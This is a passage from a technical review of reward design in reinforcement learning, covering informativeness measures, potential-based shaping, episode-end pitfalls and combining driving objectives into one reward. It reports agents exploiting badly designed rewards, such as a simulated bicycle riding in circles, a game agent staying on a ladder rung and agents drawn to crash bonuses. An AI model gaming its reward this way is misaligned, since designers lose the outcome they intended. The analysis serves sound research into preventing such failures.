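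*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) points out that sending an agent back to the start shortens the remaining search if the agent has wandered away from the goal and lengthens it if the agent has moved closer. In the task with 20 choices, the agent cannot wander away, so resets can only undo its progress.

A simple change to the reward can remove most of the wait. Sowerby and colleagues report a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons on Q-learning in tasks with no randomness, where the table starts at zero. If the agent earns +1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. If it instead loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal, learning time grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the 20 choices, that product is 2 × 20²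 = 800, so the upper bound is 800 times some constant.

The penalty leads the agent to explore, even though it contains no information about where the goal is. The estimate for each action the agent tries falls below zero in the table while the estimates for untried actions stay at zero, so an agent that picks the highest estimate will try something new. The goal reward would have much the same effect if the table started at 1 and γ were below 1, because every unrewarded step would then lower an estimate. So how informative the reward is depends partly on how the designer sets up the learner.

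A denser reward can also show the agent which way to go. In an extreme example, *Reward as Observation* (2026) trains agents that observe only their reward. Such an agent infers where it is from how the reward changes as it acts. This is infeasible in practice if the reward is given only at the goal.

### How far ahead the learner must look

One way to measure informativeness is to count how many steps a learner must look ahead before the right action scores better than the wrong one. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), turn this into a formula. Take an optimal policy π. Let Q_h(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from the current step and the next h steps if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. The h-step optimality gap is

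δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a).

At h = 0, the gap is the difference in immediate reward. In the 20-step corridor with a reward only at the goal, the gap at the start is zero for every h below 19, because neither action leads to a reward before then. If the agent instead earns +1 for each step forward and −1 for each step back, the gap is already 2 at h = 0 anywhere away from the wall.

To score a reward function, Devidze and colleagues choose several lookahead lengths h and compare the gap at each with the original reward's gap under unlimited lookahead. Any shortfall lowers the score from its maximum of zero. A program then searches for the highest-scoring reward function whose optimal policies are all optimal under the original too. The designer can limit how many states carry a reward to keep the function readable for people.

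*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis (Devidze, 2024), reports an experiment on a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. The original reward gave the agent 10 points for reaching the goal in the far corner and nothing anywhere else, and one move in ten went astray. A Q-learning agent trained on each of eight rewards, and its performance was measured with the original reward. The thesis gives the number of episodes the agent needed, averaged over 40 runs. Two of the rewards use the optimal policy's values for potential-based shaping, a way of rewarding progress that leaves the best policies unchanged.

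| Reward | Cells with a reward | Score | Episodes to 75% of full performance | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, goal only | 1 | −0.1557 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Set by hand, five cells and the goal | 6 | −0.1122 | never | never |
| Optimised, same five cells | 6 | −0.1070 | 773 | 14,252 |
| Optimised, three cells the program chose | 4 | −0.0842 | 474 | 1,514 |
| Potential-based, from the hand-set reward | 49 | −0.0797 | 79 | 146 |
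| Optimised, five cells the program chose | 6 | −0.0709 | 280 | 822 |
| Optimised, all cells | 49 | 0 | 48 | 90 |
| Potential-based, from the original reward | 49 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Rewards with better scores mostly go with faster learning. Three well-placed rewards were enough to cut training from 20,570 episodes to 1,514. But the score is only a rough guide to speed. A reward that scored −0.0797 took 146 episodes, while one with a better score of −0.0709 took 822. The two rewards with perfect scores differ by a factor of six in the number of episodes they took.

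A reward can score better and still be misaligned. The hand-set reward gave +1 for a correct move and −1 for any other move at five cells, mainly the doorways. It scored better than the original reward, but the agent never learned the task from it. Devidze attributes this to a flaw that leaves the agent stuck with a poor policy, probably because crossing a doorway back and forth earns +1 every second step. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, that is worth about 10.3 points if every move goes as intended, slightly more than the 10 points for the goal. The agent did learn when the program set the values for the same five cells, subject to the condition on optimal policies.

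The calculation requires the original reward, an optimal policy and the rules by which the environment moves from state to state. It also weights all states equally, including those the learner has already mastered or will not reach for a long time.

Sowerby and colleagues also measure lookahead, but they use the discount factor instead of a fixed number of steps. A small discount factor makes an agent short-sighted but helps algorithms such as Q-learning converge faster. The designer usually cannot change the discount factor, since it is part of the problem, but can choose a reward under which even a short-sighted agent would behave correctly. The subjective discount of a reward is the smallest discount factor γ̃ for which the target policy stays optimal at every value from γ̃ up to the real γ. A low subjective discount means the agent could find the right behaviour without looking far ahead.

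Their method takes the target policy and the environment's rules as input, and chooses reward values between −1 and +1. It uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, to maximise the action gap, which is the margin by which the value of the best action exceeds that of the next best. In every state, the value of the target policy's action must exceed that of every other action by at least this margin, at both the real discount and the subjective one. A larger margin makes small errors in the agent's estimates less likely to change its choice.

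Sowerby and colleagues tested their program's reward on a small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The grid has a goal and a lava pit, and the agent slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. The textbook's reward is −0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. The program's reward was −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1. They trained a Q-learning agent on each reward for 100,000 steps and counted the steps at which its preferred action matched the target policy. Averaged over 100 runs, the count was 83,666 with the textbook's reward and 88,364 with the program's, so the agent preferred a wrong action 29 per cent less often with the program's reward.

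Both rewards lead to the same policy in this grid, but they imply different attitudes to risk. If we ignore step penalties, a gamble between the goal and the lava is worth taking under the textbook's reward when the chance of success is above 50 per cent, and under the new reward when it is above 62 per cent. The two rewards could therefore lead to different behaviour in another grid, so a designer who replaces a reward to speed up learning should repeat the indifference test.

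A second experiment used a chain of 60 states, with the agent at one end, the goal at the other and γ = 0.95. Discounting reduces a reward of +1 at the goal to about 0.05 at the starting end, where a step in the wrong direction lowers the agent's discounted return by 0.0024. With a penalty of 1 per step, the same mistake lowers the return by 0.0485, 20 times as much. The agent learned much faster with the penalty.

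Adding rewards along the way does not always help, because a dense reward is informative only if it separates good actions from bad ones. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state and set its reward to −0.7, a little better than the −1 for ordinary steps. The agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals at all. It learned much faster when the subgoal rewards rose gradually towards the goal, a change that lowered the subjective discount from 0.951 to 0.823. A carefully designed reward for every state lowered the subjective discount to 0.213, but another dense reward, with an action gap close to zero, did much worse.

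The subjective discount is also an imperfect predictor of learning speed. In the lava grid, learning was fastest at an intermediate value, not at the lowest one the program could reach. Sowerby and colleagues tested small problems and used Q-learning almost exclusively, though they mention similar early results with one other algorithm.

### How much one update achieves

Both measures of lookahead give a reward the same score whether the learner is a beginner or nearly finished. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) propose a measure that includes the learner's current policy. To compute this measure exactly, the designer lets the learner make one update on a candidate reward and then scores the resulting policy against the true reward. The candidate that produces the highest-scoring policy is the most informative at that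 moment.

Running an update for every candidate is expensive and requires access to the learning algorithm, so Devidze and colleagues derive an approximation that avoids it. For each state and action, it multiplies two differences:

- how much better the action is than the learner's average choice in that state, judged by the true reward and a good target policy;
- how much more the candidate reward pays for the action than for the learner's average choice.

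The product is positive when the candidate reward is higher for better actions. The formula weights this product by how often the learner and the target policy each visit the state, and by the probability of the action under the learner's policy, which appears twice. It then adds up the weighted products.

A state with two actions shows how the score changes as the learner improves. Suppose that the good action is truly worth 2 points more than the bad one, and that the candidate reward pays 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad. If the learner chooses the good action with probability p, the state contributes 4p²(1 − p)² to the score, before weighting for visits. When the learner chooses at random, p is 0.5 and the contribution is 0.25. When p reaches 0.99, the contribution is only 0.0004, because the learner has almost nothing left to learn from the reward in that state.

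The contribution is just as small when p is 0.01. A learner that almost never tries the good action can gain little from a reward for it within one update, however large the reward. Similarly, because of the weight for the learner's visits, a reward for reaching a distant goal contributes almost nothing while the learner rarely gets near it. The measure is therefore higher when a reward is for something the learner already does sometimes and could do more often. Because it covers only one update, it can undervalue a reward that would help later.

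Devidze and colleagues used the measure to redesign the reward repeatedly during training. They tested this in a four-room grid and in a task where the agent has to pick up a key before going to the goal. They compared it with rewards that stayed fixed throughout, including one based on the 2021 lookahead score. In one set of runs, the learner began by choosing actions at random. In another, the learners began with various bad habits, such as choosing a wrong action half the time at the doorways. The adaptive reward led to the fastest learning in both sets, and its advantage was larger for the learners with bad habits.

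Both test environments were small. Devidze also warns in the thesis that a changing reward could make learning unstable. The designers partly guarded against this by updating the policy more often than the reward.

### How much of the environment the learner can ignore

Informative rewards also save time by letting a learner leave most of the environment unexplored. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, study this effect. They assume that the designer can supply a rough value function Ṽ, a guess at the return available from each state, and that the true optimal value V* is never more than β times the guess:

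V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s.

A factor β close to 1 means that the guess Ṽ is good. The algorithm builds on UCBVI, an established method that encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions the agent has rarely tried. Unlike UCBVI, it scales the bonus with Ṽ, so the bonus is smaller for states with a low guessed value, and it caps each state's estimated value at βṼ.

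This cap lets the agent ignore parts of the environment. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and its best possible return is 0.8, which it gets by going left. The guess for the value of the first state on the right is 0.3. If β is 2, that state can be worth at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the agent soon stops going right and never explores anything beyond that state. If β is 3, the cap is 0.9, which is above 0.8, so the agent has to explore the right side to find out whether it is better.

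Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on the algorithm's regret, the total reward it loses during training compared with following the best policy from the start. The term that grows fastest with the number of episodes depends on the states that the agent cannot rule out in this way, not on the size of the whole environment.

The experiments tested the algorithm in three simulated mazes with a reward only at the goal: an open grid, a single corridor, and a double corridor in which the agent starts in the middle and half of the maze is irrelevant. Each guess was created by multiplying the true values by random factors. The full algorithm generally learned faster than ordinary UCBVI, and the cap usually contributed more than the scaled bonus. The gain was largest in the double corridor, where the agent could dismiss the irrelevant side, and much smaller in the single corridor, where all exploration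 leads the same way.

Moderate errors in the guess made little difference, but large ones slowed learning, especially in the corridors. According to the appendix, the largest setting multiplied the true values by random factors from 0.1 to 1.9, so the guess for a state on the only path to the goal could be a tenth of its true value. Adding random noise to the guess in the single corridor also hurt performance, though the agent still did better than with no guess. These results are averages of only three runs on small mazes, and Gupta and colleagues note that the method may behave quite differently with neural networks.

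### The same reward for different learners

How useful a reward is for learning depends on what the learner can already do. The metre reward helps a beginner learn to use the throttle and stay on the road. A competent driver already does both and still has to learn which exit to take and when to brake for comfort, but nearly all of its reasonable choices earn the same metre reward. The arrival reward helps a beginner little, but once a car reaches its destination on half of its trips, this reward separates the good trips from the bad ones. Similarly, a language model in training learns nothing from a question if all of its attempts receive the same score.

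How much help a learner needs from the reward depends on its algorithm as well as its stage of training. In the 20-step corridor, an agent that can plan 20 steps ahead with an accurate map needs only the goal reward, while Q-learning that starts with a table of zeros benefits greatly from a step penalty.

Only the part of the reward that guides learning should change as the learner changes, because the goal stays the same. Knox and colleagues argued this about collision penalties. Evolution seems to have combined guidance and the goal in the same reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) draws on earlier simulations in which evolved reward functions often rewarded useful means as well as final goals, because this sped up learning.

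### What the designer must already know

Most of these measures require knowledge that a designer with a new problem does not have. The lookahead score requires the true reward and an optimal policy, the subjective discount requires a target policy, and the adaptive measure requires the true reward and a target policy that is at least fairly good. A designer who already had an optimal driving policy could install it in the car without training another. Devidze and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that shaping with the optimal values makes learning trivial, so the 15 episodes in the table above do not show what a designer could achieve on an unsolved problem.

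The measures are still useful when the teacher knows the solution but the learner cannot simply copy it. Devidze and colleagues give the example of people learning from educational games. A designer can also solve a simplified version of a problem and use the solution to build a reward for the full version. The 2021 paper did this for a task in which an agent moves along a continuous line, picks up a key near one end and carries it to the other. It divided the line into 20 segments, solved this coarse version and designed a reward from the solution. An agent working with a finer division of the line learned the task from the designed reward but not from the original one.

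Gupta and colleagues require the least prior knowledge, since a rough guess will do. They suggest using the distance to the goal in a maze, or the value function of a robot already trained in simulation. For the car, the guess could come from a navigation system's estimate of the remaining travel time. They also argue that some prior knowledge is necessary, because a shaping function with no information about the optimal policy or its value cannot improve on the guarantees their algorithm has without shaping.

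The effect of a poor guess also depends on how the designer uses it. Gupta and colleagues describe adding the guess directly to the reward as common practice. When they did this with a poor guess in another experiment, the agent got stuck far from the goal. In their own algorithm, the guess influences the exploration bonus less as the agent gains experience. The agent reached the goal with this algorithm, even though the guess was the same.

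## Adding rewards for progress without changing the goal

Shaping reward is extra reward that a designer adds to guide learning, separate from the reward that measures the wanted outcome. It can greatly reduce the training an agent needs, but it can also give the agent a different task from the one the designer intended.

In the classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent earned reward whenever it rode towards the goal and was not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

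### Why the bicycle went in circles

Suppose the bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal and earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer and 0 for each metre it moves further away. Riding straight to the goal earns a total of 1,000 points. A lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius takes the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal and then 40 metres further away, so each lap earns 40 points. After 26 laps it has earned 1,040 points, and it can keep earning more by circling.

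Now suppose the bicycle also loses 1 point for each metre it moves away from the goal. The lap then earns 40 − 40 = 0, as would a lap of any other radius, and the straight ride still earns 1,000.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, give a general formula for the first kind of bonus. Over any closed loop, it adds up to half the sum of the absolute changes in distance, so the total is positive unless the distance never changes. They tried such a bonus in two small grid mazes, where stepping back and forth between neighbouring cells forever earns about 2.0 points after discounting, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents they trained with it learned the task.

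### Rewarding the change in potential

The signed reward works for any measure of progress, not just distance. A potential function Φ assigns a number to each state, higher for states that seem closer to success. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. The agent earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′.

Discounting calls for one correction. If the bicycle moves a metre closer and then a metre back, the loss comes one step later than the gain and counts for slightly less, so the agent keeps a profit of 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, repeating this for ever is worth about half a point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, removed the profit by discounting the new potential:

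F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)].

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum telescopes to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the potential of the final state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). In a run that never ends, the total approaches the same value as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

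The agent cannot change its starting state, so its behaviour does not affect this total. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The best policy stays the best and the rest keep their order, which matters to anyone comparing half-trained agents by their returns.

Klassen reaches the same result through the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping the terms gives

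Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F(s, s′) + γ max (Q*(s′, ·) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it cannot change which action has the highest value.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Without discounting, a shaping reward that is not potential-based must give different totals for at least two routes between the same two states, because if all routes agreed, the total collected on the way to each state would serve as its potential. If the totals differ by 1 point, someone could construct a task in which the route with the smaller bonus is better by half a point under the original reward, and the shaping would make the agent choose the wrong route. In course slides from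 Brown University (2024), the condition is that the shaping rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero.

The converse covers the case where the designer knows nothing about the environment. It doesn't establish whether a particular bonus does harm in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

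### The ideal potential

The best choice of Φ is V*, the return an optimal agent would expect from each state. The agent's reward for a step is then

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s),

which averages zero for the best action and less than zero for every other. The right action is the best one at once, and the agent has no need to look further ahead.

This is circular in practice, because V* is what the learning algorithm is supposed to find. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. In one of their grids, each step cost 1 point and a move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time, with a random move otherwise. An attempted step towards the goal therefore gains about 0.8 of a cell, and the estimate was

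Φ(s) = −(cells to the goal)/0.8.

A state ten cells from the goal gets a potential of −12.5. They also tried half this potential in the same grid. For a harder grid, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on the number of flags left and a guess at the length of the whole journey. Such potentials require some idea of how long the task takes, which a designer often has, but don't require knowing the best route.

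### A starting guess in disguise

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. The first receives potential-based shaping rewards in addition to the true reward. The second receives only the true reward, but Φ(s) is added to every entry for state s in its Q-table before training starts. If both have the same experiences, their entries change by the same amount at every update.

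For example, suppose that Φ(s) = 2, Φ(s′) = 3, the true reward is 0, γ is 1, and one update moves the entry halfway to its target.

- The first agent's entries start at 0. It receives a shaping reward of 3 − 2 = 1, so its target is 1 and its entry for s rises from 0 to 0.5.
- The second agent's entries start at 2 for s and 3 for s′. It receives nothing, its target is 3, and its entry for s rises from 2 to 2.5.

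Both entries rose by 0.5 and remain 2 apart. The gap is the same for every action in s, and nearly all learners choose actions by comparing entries within a state, so the two agents behave alike. The second agent trains on the true reward alone, so its goal is the original one. The shaping therefore contributes only a starting guess. Sutton and Barto likewise advise designers to put knowledge about good behaviour in the initial value function.

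Wiewiora concludes that a designer whose learner keeps a table should enter the guess in the table and leave the reward alone. Neural networks have no table entries to fill in, so shaping remains a convenient way to supply the guess. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive a similar identity for algorithms that train a policy alongside a separate value estimate, but it holds only approximately if the software rescales rewards during training, as theirs did.

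The equivalence also means that shaping can slow learning in the same way as bad starting values. Wiewiora warns that a table which starts too low can make the search for a goal take exponentially long. Even Φ = V* does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested this potential on a 25 by 25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. With every table entry starting at 1 or at −1, the agent had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. The best actions earn exactly 0 under this potential, so an agent that starts at 1 finds that every action is worse than its starting estimate and has to try them all, while one that starts at −1 may keep repeating the first wrong action it tries. Starting at 0 worked much better, though performance took a long time to become stable. The best result came from a starting value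 that the paper gives as 0.01, although the reasoning implies a slightly negative number.

### What happens when a run ends

The proof requires the potential to be zero in the final state of a run. If this requirement is ignored, a crash again scores higher than staying parked. Suppose a car's potential is minus the number of metres left on an 8 km route, and γ is 1. The table gives the total shaping reward for four drives, assuming the roundabout is 1 km from the start.

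| Drive | Final potential left as it is | Final potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Stays parked until time runs out | 0 | 8,000 |
| Circles the roundabout until time runs out | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Collides after 6 km | 6,000 | 8,000 |

In both columns, circling the roundabout for an hour no longer adds to the reward for the kilometre driven to reach it. But if the final potential stays as it is, crashing earns 6,000 points more than staying parked, and the true reward would need a collision penalty larger than that to make crashing the worse option. Setting the final potential to zero gives all four drives the same total progress reward, so only the true reward affects their ranking.

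Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a starker example in which an agent can end its run in one of two states. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the ending with no true reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including at a time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential unchanged at the time limit, which they treat as an interruption. After 324 steps at γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most 4 per cent of the largest potential.

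As a side effect, the rule can give an agent a large reward at the moment it fails. In the table, the car that collides with 2 km to go gets 2,000 points on impact. The total is the same as for arriving, but a beginner that responds mostly to immediate rewards may learn that colliding is good. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate the effect in a maze where stepping into lava ends the run. With a potential based on straight-line distance, a step into lava halfway along the route earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. They predicted that this potential would cause more deaths early in training, and it caused more than twice as many. Adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the endings turns the lava bonus into a penalty, but the agent then also loses nearly 1 point on the final step into the goal.

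### Potentials that point the wrong way

A guarantee about the best policy gives little indication of how fast an agent will find it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used mazes of 9 by 9 cells, with a single line of wall or lava between the start and the goal and one gap in that line. The agent saw only the 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 cells near it, and the layout changed with every run. In the lava maze, with ten runs in each condition, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with the goal reward alone. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit, presumably because it rewards the agent for walking up to the barrier instead of along it to the gap.

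In the maze with a wall and the smaller view, even some agents trained with the better potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task.

Discounting adds another complication, which Müller and Kudenko analyse for smoothly varying potentials. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the car's potential is the number of metres it has covered. At 5,000 metres, moving forward by 1 metre earns 0.99 × 5,001 − 5,000 = −49.01, and standing still earns −50. If the potential is instead minus the 3,000 metres still to go, moving forward earns 30.99 and standing still earns 30. Moving forward earns 0.99 more in both versions, but the first penalises the car for making progress and the second rewards it for standing still. The difference between the versions cancels out over a whole run, but it can mislead an agent early in training, when the agent compares an action it has just tried with others it has not. Khabibullaev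 and Dandekar suspected that such a bonus for standing still was making their agents loop, but shifting the potential to remove the bonus did not stop the looping.

### Shaping in published driving rewards

Designers often add shaping without any of these precautions. Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed, 13 clearly used shaping and another two arguably did. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers they studied closely. None of the eight separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy. Only two, by Jaritz and colleagues and by Toromanoff and colleagues, acknowledged using shaping.

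The shaping terms encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, keep away from other vehicles or steer straight at all times. Huegle and colleagues penalised lane changes, which is sensible on an empty motorway but also discourages a car from moving over to give more room to a pedestrian or an erratic driver. The penalty is also not potential-based, because a car that changes lane and later returns is penalised twice with no offsetting reward. A potential-based version would penalise the car for leaving its preferred lane and give an offsetting reward when it returned.

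Rewards for true goals can also conflict. For example, a reward for saving fuel discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. A car that gives up safety to stay in its lane gains nothing anyone wanted, but Knox and colleagues argue that a trade-off between true goals can raise the overall score. They add that with correct weights, avoiding the danger would far outweigh saving fuel.

They concede that this classification is subjective when a paper does not define its true goal. Keeping away from other vehicles, for instance, could count as a hint about avoiding collisions or as part of passengers' comfort. The lack of separation between hints and the true goal is the more important result. Most of the eight papers also judged their trained cars by measures other than return, and only three reported return, so readers cannot easily tell whether a car that crashed often had learned badly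 or had learned what its reward encouraged.

### When means become ends

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for reaching a better state. A common alternative is to reward it for every step it spends in such a state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines how badly this alternative can go wrong.

The paper's example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0 per step, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes it to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The true measure of success is the average reward per step, so the agent should always move on. Remaining in the intermediate state gives an average of −1, the worst possible.

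Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01, and the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal.

| Behaviour | True average reward | Average under the altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the altered reward stays in the intermediate state forever, even though the designer valued that state only a twentieth as much as the goal.

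The formal result covers any reward r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the optimal value function V*. Apart from a change of scale or a constant, r̂ equals

(1 − β)r + βV*,

where β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of confusion between means and ends. Fix any minimum value of β above zero, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises r̂ earns a true average of −1. This refutes the comforting idea that valuing the means only shapes the reward and makes the agent work as a person would.

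The theorem applies only to this three-state example, but the paper argues informally that the danger arises wherever an agent cannot visit highly rewarding states often but can linger in a state that leads to them. For example, in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a reward learned from people, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A potential-based reward with γ = 1 would have rewarded the climb once and given nothing for waiting.

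This mistake can appear in learned rewards as well as hand-designed ones. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that leads to a better situation, but the usual method treats their choice as a judgement of only what happens in the clips. Under the paper's model of such choices, if people compare single steps and the data is unlimited, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant.

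Shaping with Φ = V* uses the same function without this problem, because the agent earns the change in V* rather than V* itself. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and others showed in 2024 that a reward equal to Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the average reward per step under ideal shaping, preserves the best policies, but that agents did poorly when a learned reward only approximated it. Unlike errors in a potential, errors in a separate reward for each action do not necessarily cancel over a run.

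### The case for ordinary shaping

Many practitioners add a bonus and watch what happens. This takes one line of code, and they don't have to define a potential function or treat the ends of episodes specially. A self-driving car may receive the true reward for a drive only after minutes or hours, so it needs some earlier signal. Ordinary shaping often works, as the reward for rising air did for the simulated glider in Sutton and Barto's textbook. Practitioners can also point out that the 1999 theorem concerns the best possible policy, which a neural network with limited training may never reach.

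*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based form sped up learning only marginally, but its reward terms were much less sensitive to their scale, which made them easier to tune.

Knox and colleagues warn that shaping may speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and that the learning curve will show only the improvement. They recommend writing the true reward separately from the shaped one and reporting the return under both. This takes little effort and would reveal the loss even if the shaping stayed the same. Their remedies for the car that never moves, starting from a competent policy and using shaping only temporarily, apply here too.

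Some reward terms may be unnecessary. The *Rewards* page in the documentation for highway-env, a driving simulator, explains why the simulator has no reward for keeping a safe distance. Its designers prefer a simple reward, under which the car should learn to keep its distance anyway because the vehicle in front could brake at any time.

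## Putting time, comfort, fuel and safety into one number

Even a reward with no shaping has to combine several outcomes into one number. Designers usually do this with a weighted sum. If x₁ is the length of the trip in minutes, x₂ the fuel burned, x₃ the number of collisions and so on, the score of a drive is

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = Σ wᵢxᵢ.

Each x is an attribute, and its weight w is the number of points that one unit of that attribute adds or removes. Combining attributes into one number is called scalarisation. The designer has to choose the attributes, measure them, convert them to a common unit, set the weights and assume that the weighted values can be summed. A mistake at any of these steps can spoil the reward.

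### Choosing the attributes

Shi and Knox suggest that designers list every objective they can think of, ask why each one matters, and then ask the same about each answer. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both turn out to be about time, "avoid tolls" about cost, and "drive smoothly" about passengers' discomfort. The final list contains outcomes instead of ways to drive, which also prevents some accidental shaping.

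*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* lists nine publications whose driving rewards have no term for comfort, and reports that designers consistently overlooked fuel and cost.

Sometimes an attribute is missing because of a political decision. In November 2024, the US Department of Transportation (2024) recommended a carbon dioxide price for applicants to use in benefit-cost analyses of transport projects. A May 2025 update removed the price, and the department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) cites an executive order as the reason. The gas itself had not changed, so measurement alone could not have settled whether to include it in the analysis.

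### Measuring them

As an exercise, Knox and colleagues tried to define three attributes: progress to the destination, obeying the law and passenger experience. They had difficulty defining each one.

They considered measuring progress by the share of the route completed. Because this measure gives equal credit for every metre, a taxi service that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. A better measure would reflect how useful each drop-off point is to the passenger, which depends on the passenger's plans. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses much more by being dropped a kilometre short than someone going there for a snack. The car might estimate this roughly, or passengers could choose to tell it that a trip is important.

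The penalty for each offence is an obvious measure of how well the car obeys the law. Penalties include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and possibly time in prison, and there is no obvious rate for converting one into another. They also leave out the burden on other people, including the cost of enforcement. The designer would need a record of the traffic laws and penalties in every region where the car drives.

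Passenger experience has no agreed measure. According to *A Review of Reward Functions*, the prevailing industry standard for comfort evaluates vibrations that reach the passenger's spine, and the result depends on the passenger's age, height and length of exposure. The standard is impractical for a car whose passengers keep changing. Designers have instead penalised acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or large steering angles.

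These physical measures don't capture all of the passenger's experience. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than a passenger would like. The passenger briefly fears that the driver hasn't seen the obstacle, which is unpleasant even if the stop is safe. A survey after each ride could capture this, but people's reports of their own experiences are biased, and they may find the questions a nuisance. Knox and colleagues suggest that whether the passenger uses the service again may be more informative, but that signal would arrive much later and would also reflect the fare and the wait for a car.

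Even collisions are hard to measure well. The simplest reward deducts a fixed amount for any collision, so a scrape in a car park is penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Cai and colleagues' reward, one of those in the driving survey, deducts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points, where v is the speed in metres per second, so it at least penalises fast collisions much more than slow ones.

Shi and Knox list peak acceleration or jerk as a measurable stand-in for collisions. This measure would detect a crash into a wall, but a heavy car barely slows when it hits a pedestrian, so it could miss some of the worst collisions. They warn that an agent may exploit such stand-ins and recommend using several different ones, so that the agent can satisfy them all only by behaving roughly as the designer wants.

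### Counting the same harm twice

Attributes often overlap. For example, penalties for collisions and for repair costs both count repairs to the car. Knox and colleagues would split the collision term into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs to the car. The designer can then delete the repairs from the collision term, because the repair-cost term already includes them. Legal penalties also need to be checked for overlap, since a fine for causing a crash may count the crash again.

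Transport economists also have to deal with overlapping benefits. Under the US Department of Transportation's 2024 guidance, applicants who claimed a benefit from fewer pedestrian crashes at a new crossing could not also claim the value that pedestrians place on a marked crossing, because part of that value is a feeling of safety. The department's 2026 slides give the example of house prices, which may rise because a new road shortens journeys. Adding that rise to the value of the time saved would count the same benefit twice.

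Shi and Knox propose an algorithm for removing redundant reward terms. The designer draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it affects. A variable is covered if the reward includes it or covers all of its causes. The algorithm finds the least burdensome set of variables that covers everything the designer cares about. For example, if hard braking were the only cause of both jolts and brake wear, one term for hard braking would cover both.

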